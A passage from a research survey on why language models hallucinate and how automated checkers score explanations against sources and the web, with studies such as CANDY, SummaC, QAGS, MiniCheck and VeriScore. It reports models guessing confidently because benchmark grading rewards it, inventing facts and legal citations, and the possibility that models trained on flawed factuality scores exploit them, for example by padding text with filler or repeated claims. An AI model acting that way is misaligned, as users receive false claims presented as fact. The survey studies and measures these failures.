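This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with a 90 percent chance gains 0.6. In general, a penalty of L points makes answering worthwhile above L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 percent and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90 percent. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75 percent as 2, though its own formula gives 3.)

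The choice of grading can reverse a ranking. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. Right-or-wrong grading puts o4-mini slightly ahead. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, although neither had been told of any penalty.

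Right-or-wrong grading is also the norm. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether such grading would make a remedy look bad. They had four models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, and a model declined to answer if it judged its own two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the share of correct answers, for example from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5 and from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the questions stated the scoring rule and the remedy was adapted to that rule, it improved every model's score, with or without a penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore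 have a reason to reject the remedy, but the experiment did not test whether developers have rejected remedies for this reason.

*Paper Close Reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, doubts that grading explains as much as the paper it reviews suggests. If developers train mainly for benchmark scores, it is odd that the leading models hallucinate less while their scores keep rising. The paper's *Nature* version accepts that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. Incentives to guess may have slowed this progress, but they haven't prevented it.

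The commentator also repeated the 2025 paper's opening test, asking models for Kalai's own birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 gave no date, while DeepSeek's chat model invented one three times in a row. When the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, DeepSeek's model gave no date either.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but don't run an experiment to measure how much each contributes. It proposes one that compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model can retrieve about equally little for both kinds of question, but the honest response differs.

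### Assurance, length and elaboration

Developers often train models on human preferences. Raters choose between two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. A rater who knows little chemistry can tell that text M sounds assured and thorough, but not that its second sentence describes the wrong kind of bonds. If that rater prefers M to a more hesitant answer, training reinforces both the assured tone and the error.

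The commentary on LessWrong makes this point about graders, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a similar argument, that preference training rewards assured fluency over having grounds for a claim. These are arguments about incentives, and the measurements are mixed. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Before that stage, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. But the same paper cites studies in which preference training reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Perhaps raters recognise well-known falsehoods and miss obscure ones.

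In the study of recommender systems described earlier, people tended to rate longer explanations higher. If the people whose ratings are used to train a model do the same, the model learns to write longer explanations, which contain more statements that could be false.

An error early in an explanation can also shape the rest of it, because a model produces each word based on all the words before it, including its own. After the false claim in text M that covalent bonds hold the lattice together, a natural next sentence would be that these bonds are strong, which is why ice is hard. A correction would fit less well, so the same training that makes a text coherent also favours continuations that agree with the mistake.

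A response in *CANDY*, a study of fact-checking in Chinese by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), looks like a case of this. The claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The model's response began by stating that this was not a rumour. It then cited a supposed police report on the suspect's resentment and a supposed local government confirmation of the 12 deaths. The police had found that no such crime occurred. One example can't prove that the opening verdict caused the inventions, since the model might have produced them anyway. But each added detail supports the verdict, so a reader who looked only for contradictions would find none.

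### Flawed explanations in CANDY

Guo and colleagues had eleven models each explain their verdicts on 2,000 claims, then compared the 22,000 explanations with evidence from Chinese fact-checking sites. Two annotators labelled each explanation independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 4,891 of the explanations (22 percent) flawed and sorted these by type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Number | Share of flawed explanations |
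|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 1,703 | 35% |
| Statements that contradict known facts | 1,340 | 27% |
| Conclusions from overly broad reasoning | 716 | 15% |
| Too little information | 451 | 9% |
| Contradiction of the user's text | 362 | 7% |
| Internal contradiction | 314 | 6% |
| Failure to follow the instructions | 5 | 0.1% |

Factual errors make up 62 percent of the flaws and internal contradictions only 6 percent, so checking only for logical consistency would have missed most of the flawed explanations. Most of them came with a wrong verdict, but 428 came with a correct one, and checking only the verdict would have missed those. Of these 428 explanations, 132 contained invented facts.

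The overall rate of 22 percent is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested were trained on text that ended between 2021 and 2024. The rate also depends on the claims, nearly half of which were misinformation.

### Relevant but wrong: Colombian law

For newer models, the best evidence that an explanation can do well on one quality and badly on another comes from law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, without internet access, 737 questions that require a written answer. Language models scored each of the 11,055 answers from 0 to 1 for relevancy and for correctness. Relevancy is how directly the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is right. Correctness is mainly how well its statements agree with an expert's reference answer.

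Across all answers, the correlation between relevancy and correctness was only 0.08. Every model averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 on relevancy, but none exceeded 0.451 on correctness. Qwen2.5 72B gave the most relevant answers but scored only 0.340 on correctness. Across the 15 models, those with more relevant answers tended to be less correct (correlation −0.46), but with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.08).

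Manrique and colleagues scored relevancy, which is not the same as fluency, and did not score fluency separately. Nearly all the answers were also highly relevant, so relevancy varied too little to predict much. Still, for a reader, an answer that addresses the question directly is no safer to trust than one that strays from it. The correctness score also falls when an answer omits something from the reference or adds something to it, so a score of 0.45 does not mean that 45 percent of the statements were true.

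In a subset of 350 questions, the models cited 5,140 numbered laws or articles. A judge model classed 53.2 percent of the citations as correct, 45.2 percent as pointing to a real rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent as pointing to a rule that does not exist. Checking only that the cited rules exist would therefore have caught very few of the errors. GPT-5.4 got 90.3 percent of its citations right, and the weakest model 23.1 percent. A legal expert and two students who checked a sample agreed with the judge's warnings about citations in 91 percent of cases.

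The failures partly fit the theory of rare facts. Models did worst at naming the judge who had decided a case (0.24) and at saying whether a rule existed (0.28). They did much better at explaining the difference between two legal concepts (0.51). Some questions concerned rulings too recent to appear in the training text, so a model could only decline or guess.

The multiple-choice part of the benchmark fits the theory less well. When models chose a wrong option, they chose the same one 87 percent of the time on average. Independent guesses at an arbitrary fact would spread more evenly over the three wrong options. Manrique and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared misconceptions and attractive wrong answers. Asking a second model is therefore a weak check. A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3 percent right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent.

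Longer answers tended to be more correct, with a correlation of 0.21 across answers and 0.78 across models. Stronger models wrote more, and their additional correct content raised their scores. Length is a poor warning sign because a long answer can reflect real knowledge as well as padding.

### How often current models err

Published error rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer 30. Its errors are 10 percent of all questions, 14 percent of the questions it answered and 25 percent of those it did not answer correctly. The same calculation gives very different results for the two models on SimpleQA.

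| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions answered | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, uses the last of these shares as its hallucination rate, which is 10/40 in the invented example. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a reported rate of 4.2 percent in November 2026, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to about one in 24 of the questions it failed to answer correctly and declined the rest. If it had got 60 percent of the questions right, fewer than 2 percent of all its responses would have been wrong.

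This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, and it can be a misleading guide to how often users see errors. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0 percent. A model with 90 right answers, 5 wrong and 5 declined would make half as many errors as the model in the invented example, but its rate would be twice as high, at 50 percent.

Error rates for short answers also understate the risk of error in an explanation, which makes several claims. If each of six claims had a 95 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, about 26 percent of explanations would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster, since one false claim tends to lead to others. More explanations would then be free of errors, but the rest would have several errors each.

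Tests built on false claims give higher error rates. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on 10 false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time. Every test item concerned a false claim, so the chatbots' error rate on ordinary questions could be much lower. Newer models have also appeared since the test.

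Chatbots can also get ordinary questions wrong. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and had its staff annotate repeated answers to 22 of them. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Any error rate from this design would be a share of repeated answers, so a single difficult question could raise it day after day. Repeating the questions daily did show that the same chatbot may answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, which a single test can't show.

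## How is an explanation checked against a source text?

A program can test whether an explanation is consistent with its source by comparing the two texts, without looking anything up. Some programs compare sentences directly, and others answer the same questions from each text and compare the answers.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely the first is to support the second, contradict it or do neither. Researchers trained most of the early models on pairs of single sentences, and these models did badly with longer sources. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) tested two of them on 503 sentences from model-generated news summaries, with the articles as sources. The models' accuracy, weighted so that guessing would give 50 percent, was about 52 percent.

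The researchers' own model, FactCC, reached 74 percent. They trained it on unaltered news sentences, paraphrases, and sentences in which a program had swapped a name, number or pronoun or inserted "not". This method produces training data easily, but only for the kinds of error the program can make. In a later comparison, FactCC scored below 60 percent on two other collections of summaries.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), who made that comparison in *SummaC*, went back to ordinary entailment models and gave them smaller pieces of text. In their example, a model put the probability that an article supported a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. SummaC instead compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. For the same example, the probabilities of support were:

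| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simplest version of SummaC takes the best support for each summary sentence and averages the results:

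score = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

The low value in the last column shows which sentence lacks support, but the average can hide it in a longer text. Nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would average 0.89. The method can also reject a sentence that correctly combines facts from two source sentences, since neither source sentence supports it alone.

A second version of SummaC learns to use all the values in a column instead of only the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent on six collections of summaries, compared with 72.1 percent for the simple version. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects, so guessing gives 50 percent.

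### Contradicted or merely absent

Suppose text H, the human-written explanation of why ice floats, is the source for text M. The second sentence of M combines two true claims with a false one, so a single score for the sentence can't show which part is wrong. Each of the six atomic claims can have its own label.

| Claim in M | Label with H as the source | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water | Supported | Yes |
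| 2. The molecules lock into an open lattice | Supported | Yes |
| 3. Covalent bonds hold the lattice together | Contradicted | No |
| 4. Water expands by about 9 percent as it freezes | Supported | Yes |
| 5. Water is densest at 0 °C | Left open | No |
| 6. Ice stays at the surface because of its lower density | Supported | Yes |

H itself never mentions floating, so claims 1 and 6 count as supported only if the checker also gets the question that H answers.

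Claims 3 and 5 are both false, but H contradicts only claim 3, because it names hydrogen bonds but gives no temperature. If M had correctly said that water is densest at about 4 °C, claim 5 would still be labelled "left open". A contradiction means that at least one of the two texts is wrong, while a claim that the source leaves open may be true and has to be checked against another source.

Many checkers don't distinguish claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. FactCC has only two labels, and SummaC normally uses only the probability that the source supports a claim. Laban and colleagues treat even accurate additions as inconsistent, partly because Maynez and colleagues had found that additions by summarisation models were mostly false. That finding was about 2020 models, and the same rule penalises human writers who add true background. When Laban and colleagues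 also used the probability of contradiction, accuracy changed by one point at most. But their benchmark also had only two labels, so checkers got no credit for telling contradicted claims from absent ones.

### Putting the same questions to both texts

QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, works in four steps:

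1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. A model writes questions to which these phrases are the answers.
3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The program measures how many words the two answers share and averages the result over 20 questions.

In one example, a summary of a rugby report credited the wrong player with his first try of the season. When asked who had scored it, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" based on the summary and "Joel Moon" based on the report.

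For text M, one question might be what holds the lattice together. The answer would be "covalent bonds" from M and "hydrogen bonds" from H. For the temperature at which water is densest, M gives 0 °C and H gives no answer. The answers therefore distinguish a contradicted claim from an absent one. The score is less reliable, because "covalent bonds" and "hydrogen bonds" share one of their two words, so the false answer would get half marks.

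On one collection of news summaries, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of consistency, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. On a collection of one-sentence summaries with freer wording, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested each step separately. Accuracy ranged from 67.0 to 77.5 percent depending on which model wrote the questions, but varied by less than two points depending on which model answered them. Replacing word overlap with a trained measure of whether two answers mean the same thing raised accuracy from 71.7 to 77.5 percent. The final version gives 0 for any question the source can't answer, so its score no longer distinguishes information that is missing from the source from information that contradicts it. It reached 77.8 percent on a slightly modified version of the SummaC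 benchmark, about two points above the best entailment model.

Because the questions ask about noun phrases, they can miss false causal claims in an explanation. For example, "Ice floats because it is cold" gives the wrong cause, but no noun phrase names that cause, so questions about the sentence's nouns might not test it.

### Small trained checkers

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained small models on harder examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that implied the fact only when combined. For the claim that ice floats, the two sentences might be that ice is less dense than water and that a solid floats on a denser liquid. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing these sentences. Leaving one of them out usually produced a document that no longer supported the claim. A model trained on these examples has to combine sentences, which SummaC's cell-by-cell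 comparison doesn't do.

MiniCheck labels a claim "supported" or "unsupported". Its developers tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten collections of claims that people had checked against documents. The largest version of MiniCheck at the time, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4, 67.9 for the simple version of SummaC and 66.5 for QAFactEval. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

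### The leading checkers of 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has eleven collections and 29,320 test claims. In November 2026, "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text, held the top five places on its public leaderboard. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares these models with a system from the authors' own company, which asks up to three models about each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The table shows the paper's figures beside those from 2024.

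| Checker | Average (%) | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Reasoning steps (REVEAL) | Answers to specialists' questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 75.3 | 66.7 | 87.8 | 59.2 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters (2024) | 74.7 | 69.9 | 86.2 | 59.0 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 89.0 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 89.6 | 59.0 |
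| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 90.3 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 90.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 91.6 | 60.2 |

The 2024 averages cover ten collections and the others cover eleven, so they aren't strictly comparable. The columns for single collections are more informative. ExpertQA contains long answers to specialists' questions, which are similar to the explanations compared here. The best score on ExpertQA rose by less than two points in over two years and is still not far above guessing.

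The order of the top systems means little, because the 95 percent confidence interval for GauntletScore's average, 78.5 to 80.5, includes the averages of several rivals. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, came close with a model of only a billion parameters, trained to write a short rationale before its verdict. It reached 78.1 percent, or 79.2 with extra training on science and arithmetic. Most of its training examples came from the benchmark's development set, so it may do worse on unfamiliar material.

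Errors in the human labels also limit what the scores can show. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 benchmark items and found 6.7 percent mislabelled and 9.1 percent ambiguous. Later work therefore uses a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact. One example is *FaithLens* (2025), which describes a checker that also explains its verdicts.

### Similar accuracy, different verdicts

Two checkers with similar average accuracy may flag quite different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on the development set of LLM-AggreFact, divided into 14 datasets. The best two, GPT-4-turbo and a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, had balanced accuracies of 76.2 and 77.4 percent. Of the claims that at least one of these two flagged as unsupported, both flagged less than half in five datasets and less than 65 percent in nine.

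Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and rejected 53 percent of the unsupported ones, while the larger MiniCheck did nearly the reverse. Hobbs and Hinson found a similar imbalance in two of the newer decision models, which, used alone, accepted about 89 percent of supported claims but rejected only about 67 percent of unsupported ones.

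These mistakes distort estimates of how often a model errs. On summaries of media interviews, all five of Godbole and Jia's checkers had balanced accuracies between 68 and 72 percent, but three underestimated the error rate of every model and two overestimated it. GPT-4-turbo's estimate was up to 12.9 percentage points too low for single claims and up to 29.8 points too low for whole summaries. No checker reversed a ranking in which one model was clearly better than another, but the two best checkers often found differences between models that did not exist or missed real ones.

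Published rates of unsupported statements need the same caution. Hobbs and Hinson report that on Vectara's leaderboard for summaries, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent in October 2026. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent. Differences of this size are within the range of error that Godbole and Jia measured, so they may not mean that newer models add more unsupported material.

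A small set of human labels can make estimates of a model's error rate more accurate. Godbole and Jia used labelled outputs from one model to adjust the cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported", then estimated the error rates of other models. On one dataset, the average error of the estimates fell from 15.4 to 6.0 percentage points.

### Scores that follow the wording

Checkers often rely on the words a claim shares with the source. In summaries and long answers, Godbole and Jia's checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that had many word pairs in common with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that were worded differently from the source. M's sentence about the lattice repeats much of H's wording but replaces "hydrogen" with "covalent", an error of the kind these checkers often miss. They could also reject a good paraphrase written for a lay reader.

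Long sources cause another problem, because some checkers split them into sections and test a claim against each section separately. When Godbole and Jia made the larger MiniCheck split sources this way, it labelled claims as supported 6 percent less often on average. In 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10 percent of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported when the split separated words that appeared in the claim.

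Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six checkers, including SummaC, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini prompted to grade summaries. They first trained a simple classifier that used only surface features, such as word overlap. All six checkers did worse on the summaries this classifier got wrong, and the older ones did much worse.

The researchers then added text that did not change a summary's meaning. SummaC, MiniCheck and two other trained checkers scored the fragment "the document discusses" on its own over 0.2 points higher than real summaries. Adding such phrases to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In an example the researchers chose for its effect, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the statement that water has a "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" after the statement raised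 its score to 0.49, just below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The filler barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores. Ramprasad and Wallace consider the model the most reliable of the six, although its scores partly reflected what it had learned about the subject in training.

### When the source is a table of numbers

Numbers are difficult for checkers that compare wording. According to H, freezing water takes up about 9 percent more volume. To verify from this that ice is about 8 percent less dense, a checker has to divide 1 by 1.09, which gives roughly 0.92. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right result and half with a plausible wrong one. The larger MiniCheck classified 51.3 percent correctly and ThinknCheck 52.2 percent, barely better than guessing. Extra training that included 398 such claims raised ThinknCheck's accuracy to 61.0 percent.

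For tables with a known layout, extracting the numbers and comparing them directly is safer. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) does this for explanations of another model's predictions, using tables from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. In one example, a model predicts whether a football team will win the "man of the match" award. The team's 2 goals raise the predicted probability by 0.134, and its 8 attempts at goal lower it by 0.051.

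One language model turns the table into a short narrative. A second model reads the narrative and extracts each input's rank by importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value. A program then calculates the share of ranks, signs and values that match the table. If the first model wrote that the 8 attempts had improved the team's chances, the sign would be wrong even if the value was right. The comparison is exact, but the second model can misread the narrative.

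The narratives also give reasons that the table can't confirm, such as the claim that goals help a player stand out. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried checking these with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". But a common misconception can have a perplexity as low as that of a fact.

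### Errors in the source

Comparing an explanation with its source cannot show that the source is wrong. If the source H named covalent bonds, an explanation that correctly named hydrogen bonds would count as contradicted. Similarly, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assume that the SHAP table is correct, so a narrative can match it perfectly and still misdescribe how the prediction model works.

Ramprasad and Wallace's results suggest that a language model used as a checker rarely uses its own knowledge to detect a false source. They gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles rewritten to support a false claim, then had it score one summary that repeated the falsehood and another that stated the truth. It scored the true summary higher in only 3.1 percent of cases.

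## How is an explanation checked against the world, claim by claim?

When an explanation has no source, or the source may be wrong, a checker needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an encyclopedia or the web. Most methods follow the same six steps, shown here with text M about floating ice:

1. Split the text. A language model cuts it into atomic claims, of which M contains six.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "It expands by about 9 percent" becomes "Water expands by about 9 percent as it freezes", because a search engine can't know what "it" refers to.
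3. Drop what nobody can check. M has nothing of this kind, but "Ice is a beautiful thing" would go.
4. Retrieve evidence. A program searches for each remaining claim.
5. Decide. A language model reads the search results and labels the claim "supported" or "unsupported". A page saying that water is densest at about 4 °C would count against M's claim of 0 °C.
6. Aggregate. The program turns the labels into a score, usually the factual precision, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

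A mistake in an early step carries over to the later ones. Explanations are especially prone to mistakes in the first step, when a model splits the text into claims, because the split can drop the causal link between them. For example, a model might split "Ice floats because it is cold" into "Ice floats" and "Ice is cold". Evidence supports both claims, so the explanation scores 100 percent even though it is false.

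### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*FActScore* (2023), by Min and colleagues, made this approach a standard way to score long texts. The method calculates the share of each text's atomic claims that a chosen knowledge source supports, then averages these shares over all the prompts that a model answers. ChatGPT scored only 58 percent. Min and colleagues also automated the procedure, with an error rate below 2 percent, and used it to score 6,500 texts that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

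The score measures whether claims are consistent with a chosen source large enough to stand in for the world, so it depends on which source is chosen. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind it: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Equal weighting suits explanations poorly, since a wrong cause does more damage than a wrong date. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) instead weights claims in veterinary answers by the harm an error could do.

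In 2024, SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method beyond biographies, the only texts FActScore's claim extraction was designed for. In the original version, as described in *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged claims using Google search results. SAFE also added two steps, in which a language model clears up vague references and removes claims irrelevant to the question. SAFE is expensive to run. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 calls for one relevant claim: two to a language model to make the claim self-contained and test its relevance, five to write search queries, five to the search engine and one for the verdict.

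Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that FActScore and SAFE assume evidence could prove every claim true or false. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. It uses the surrounding sentences to extract each claim, so it needs no separate step to resolve references, and it has no relevance check. They also found that a model's score on one task, such as writing biographies, doesn't necessarily correlate with its score on another, such as answering questions at length. A good score for biographies is therefore weak evidence that a model explains things correctly.

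*VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version of VeriScore, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. "Water is densest at 0 °C" clearly fits this definition. "Ice floats because it is less dense than water" is harder to classify because it links two states. A model that followed the definition strictly might split it into two claims and lose the causal link.

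All three methods are still in use, now with newer models. Liu and colleagues used them and a fourth tool to check summaries.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Precision alone rewards saying little. The answer "Ice floats" contains one claim, which is true, so its precision is perfect. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a measure of how many supported claims a text contains. If S is the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims, and K the number of supported claims that a good answer should have, then:

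P = S/T

R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

P is precision and R is recall at K. F1@K is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. With K = 4, "Ice floats" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/4, so its F1@4 is 0.40.

Evidence supports four of the six claims in text M, including one that repeats the first claim. The table shows M's scores with and without the repeated claim, alongside those for the human-written text H, whose four claims are all true.

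| Text | S | T | P | R at K = 4 | F1@4 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, counting the repeated claim | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| M, without the repeated claim | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| H | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

Repeating a claim raised M's score from 0.67 to 0.80 without adding any information. Repeating it another five times would give M 9 supported claims out of 11 and an F1@4 of 0.90, with both errors still in place.

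The score also depends on K. With K = 10, the short and entirely correct text H gets only 0.57. *HalluLens* reports a similar effect in published results for SAFE's benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 but 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8 percent, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64 because it made fewer supported claims.

SAFE bases K on the length of answer that people prefer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which evaluates models with VeriScore, describes K as the number of correct claims expected in the subject area. In either case, recall counts true claims whether or not the explanation needs them. At K = 4, four true statements about icebergs would earn full recall even if they didn't explain why ice floats.

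### How stable are the scores?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested VeriScore on answers from a small Llama model and from five versions of it, each trained with a published method for making models more factual. The prompts were 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual instructions, called Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore checked each claim against ten web search results.

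Irrelevant claims were common. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version replied that it had no information about him, then stated that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. VeriScore correctly counted such statements as supported. It also counted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" twice, once with "an" instead of "a". For the models that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims with a language model lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. Such a filter would not remove the repeated claim in text M, because that claim is relevant.

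Extraction was also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Text M shows how this can change a score. If one run extracts "its molecules lock into an open lattice held together by covalent bonds" as a single claim, that claim is false, and M has three supported claims out of five. If another run splits it into two claims, one of them is supported, and M has four out of six.

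F1@K also depended on which other models were in the comparison, because Amatya and colleagues set K to the median number of claims a group of models produced. On biographies, the untrained model's score for the same responses fell from 0.442 to 0.331 as K rose from 5 to 29. The order of the models hardly changed, so a ranking based on one K is more reliable than the scores.

Changing the evidence had the largest effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. For the untrained model, it fell from 35 to 14 percent. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Some claims must have lost support because the articles leave information out, since VeriScore gives a true claim without evidence the same label as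 a false one. Two of the trained models also moved from below the untrained one to above it in the ranking.

*FactAlign* (2024) found that replacing Google with Wikipedia made very little difference to SAFE. With Wikipedia, the number of supported claims per response correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's original count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Amatya and colleagues, because they allowed only one article per biography, while *FactAlign* used a retriever that could search across Wikipedia. Two sets of counts can also correlate highly when one is consistently lower.

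### The human audit

Two of the paper's authors labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They chose the claims so that supported and unsupported verdicts were equally common. They agreed on whether web evidence supported the claim for 78 percent of the claims they both labelled. Both thought 24 of the 300 weren't claims.

Among the claims on which the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. VeriScore therefore makes models look less factual than they are. On average, it accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in a biography by the untrained model, or 43 percent. If the audit's rates held for all of these claims, the evidence would support about 62 percent. This estimate is rough because the rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

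The relevance filter made the same kind of mistake. The annotators agreed with 99 percent of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55 percent of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits.

The audit covers less than these percentages suggest. The annotators had to judge each claim only from the retrieved evidence, not their own knowledge, so they tested whether VeriScore's verdicts followed from its search results. They did not check whether those results were right or whether a better search would have found more.

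### Training models on these scores

The flaws matter more when developers use a score as a training reward, because a model can learn to exploit them. One of the five methods, FactGRPO, rewards a model mainly for the share of its claims that are supported, with a small bonus for relevance. The answer that described garden designers in general scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality and 0 for relevance.

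None of the five methods reproduced in full when Amatya and colleagues first tested each in its original setting.

| Method | What they could reproduce | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | More factual biographies than with ordinary training, by 2.6 points (published: 5.6) | No loss of helpfulness: its answers won 37.7% of comparisons with ordinary training (published: 51.2%) |
| FactAlign | A gain of 2.7 points in F1@100 for the released model | A gain from retraining: F1@100 fell by 2.6 points |
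| KnowRL | A higher score on SimpleQA, from 2.0 to 5.7 (published: 1.9 to 4.6) | The level of reward reached in training |
| FactGRPO | None of the published gains | Higher precision with more detail: precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points (published: 21.2), and the number of supported claims fell |
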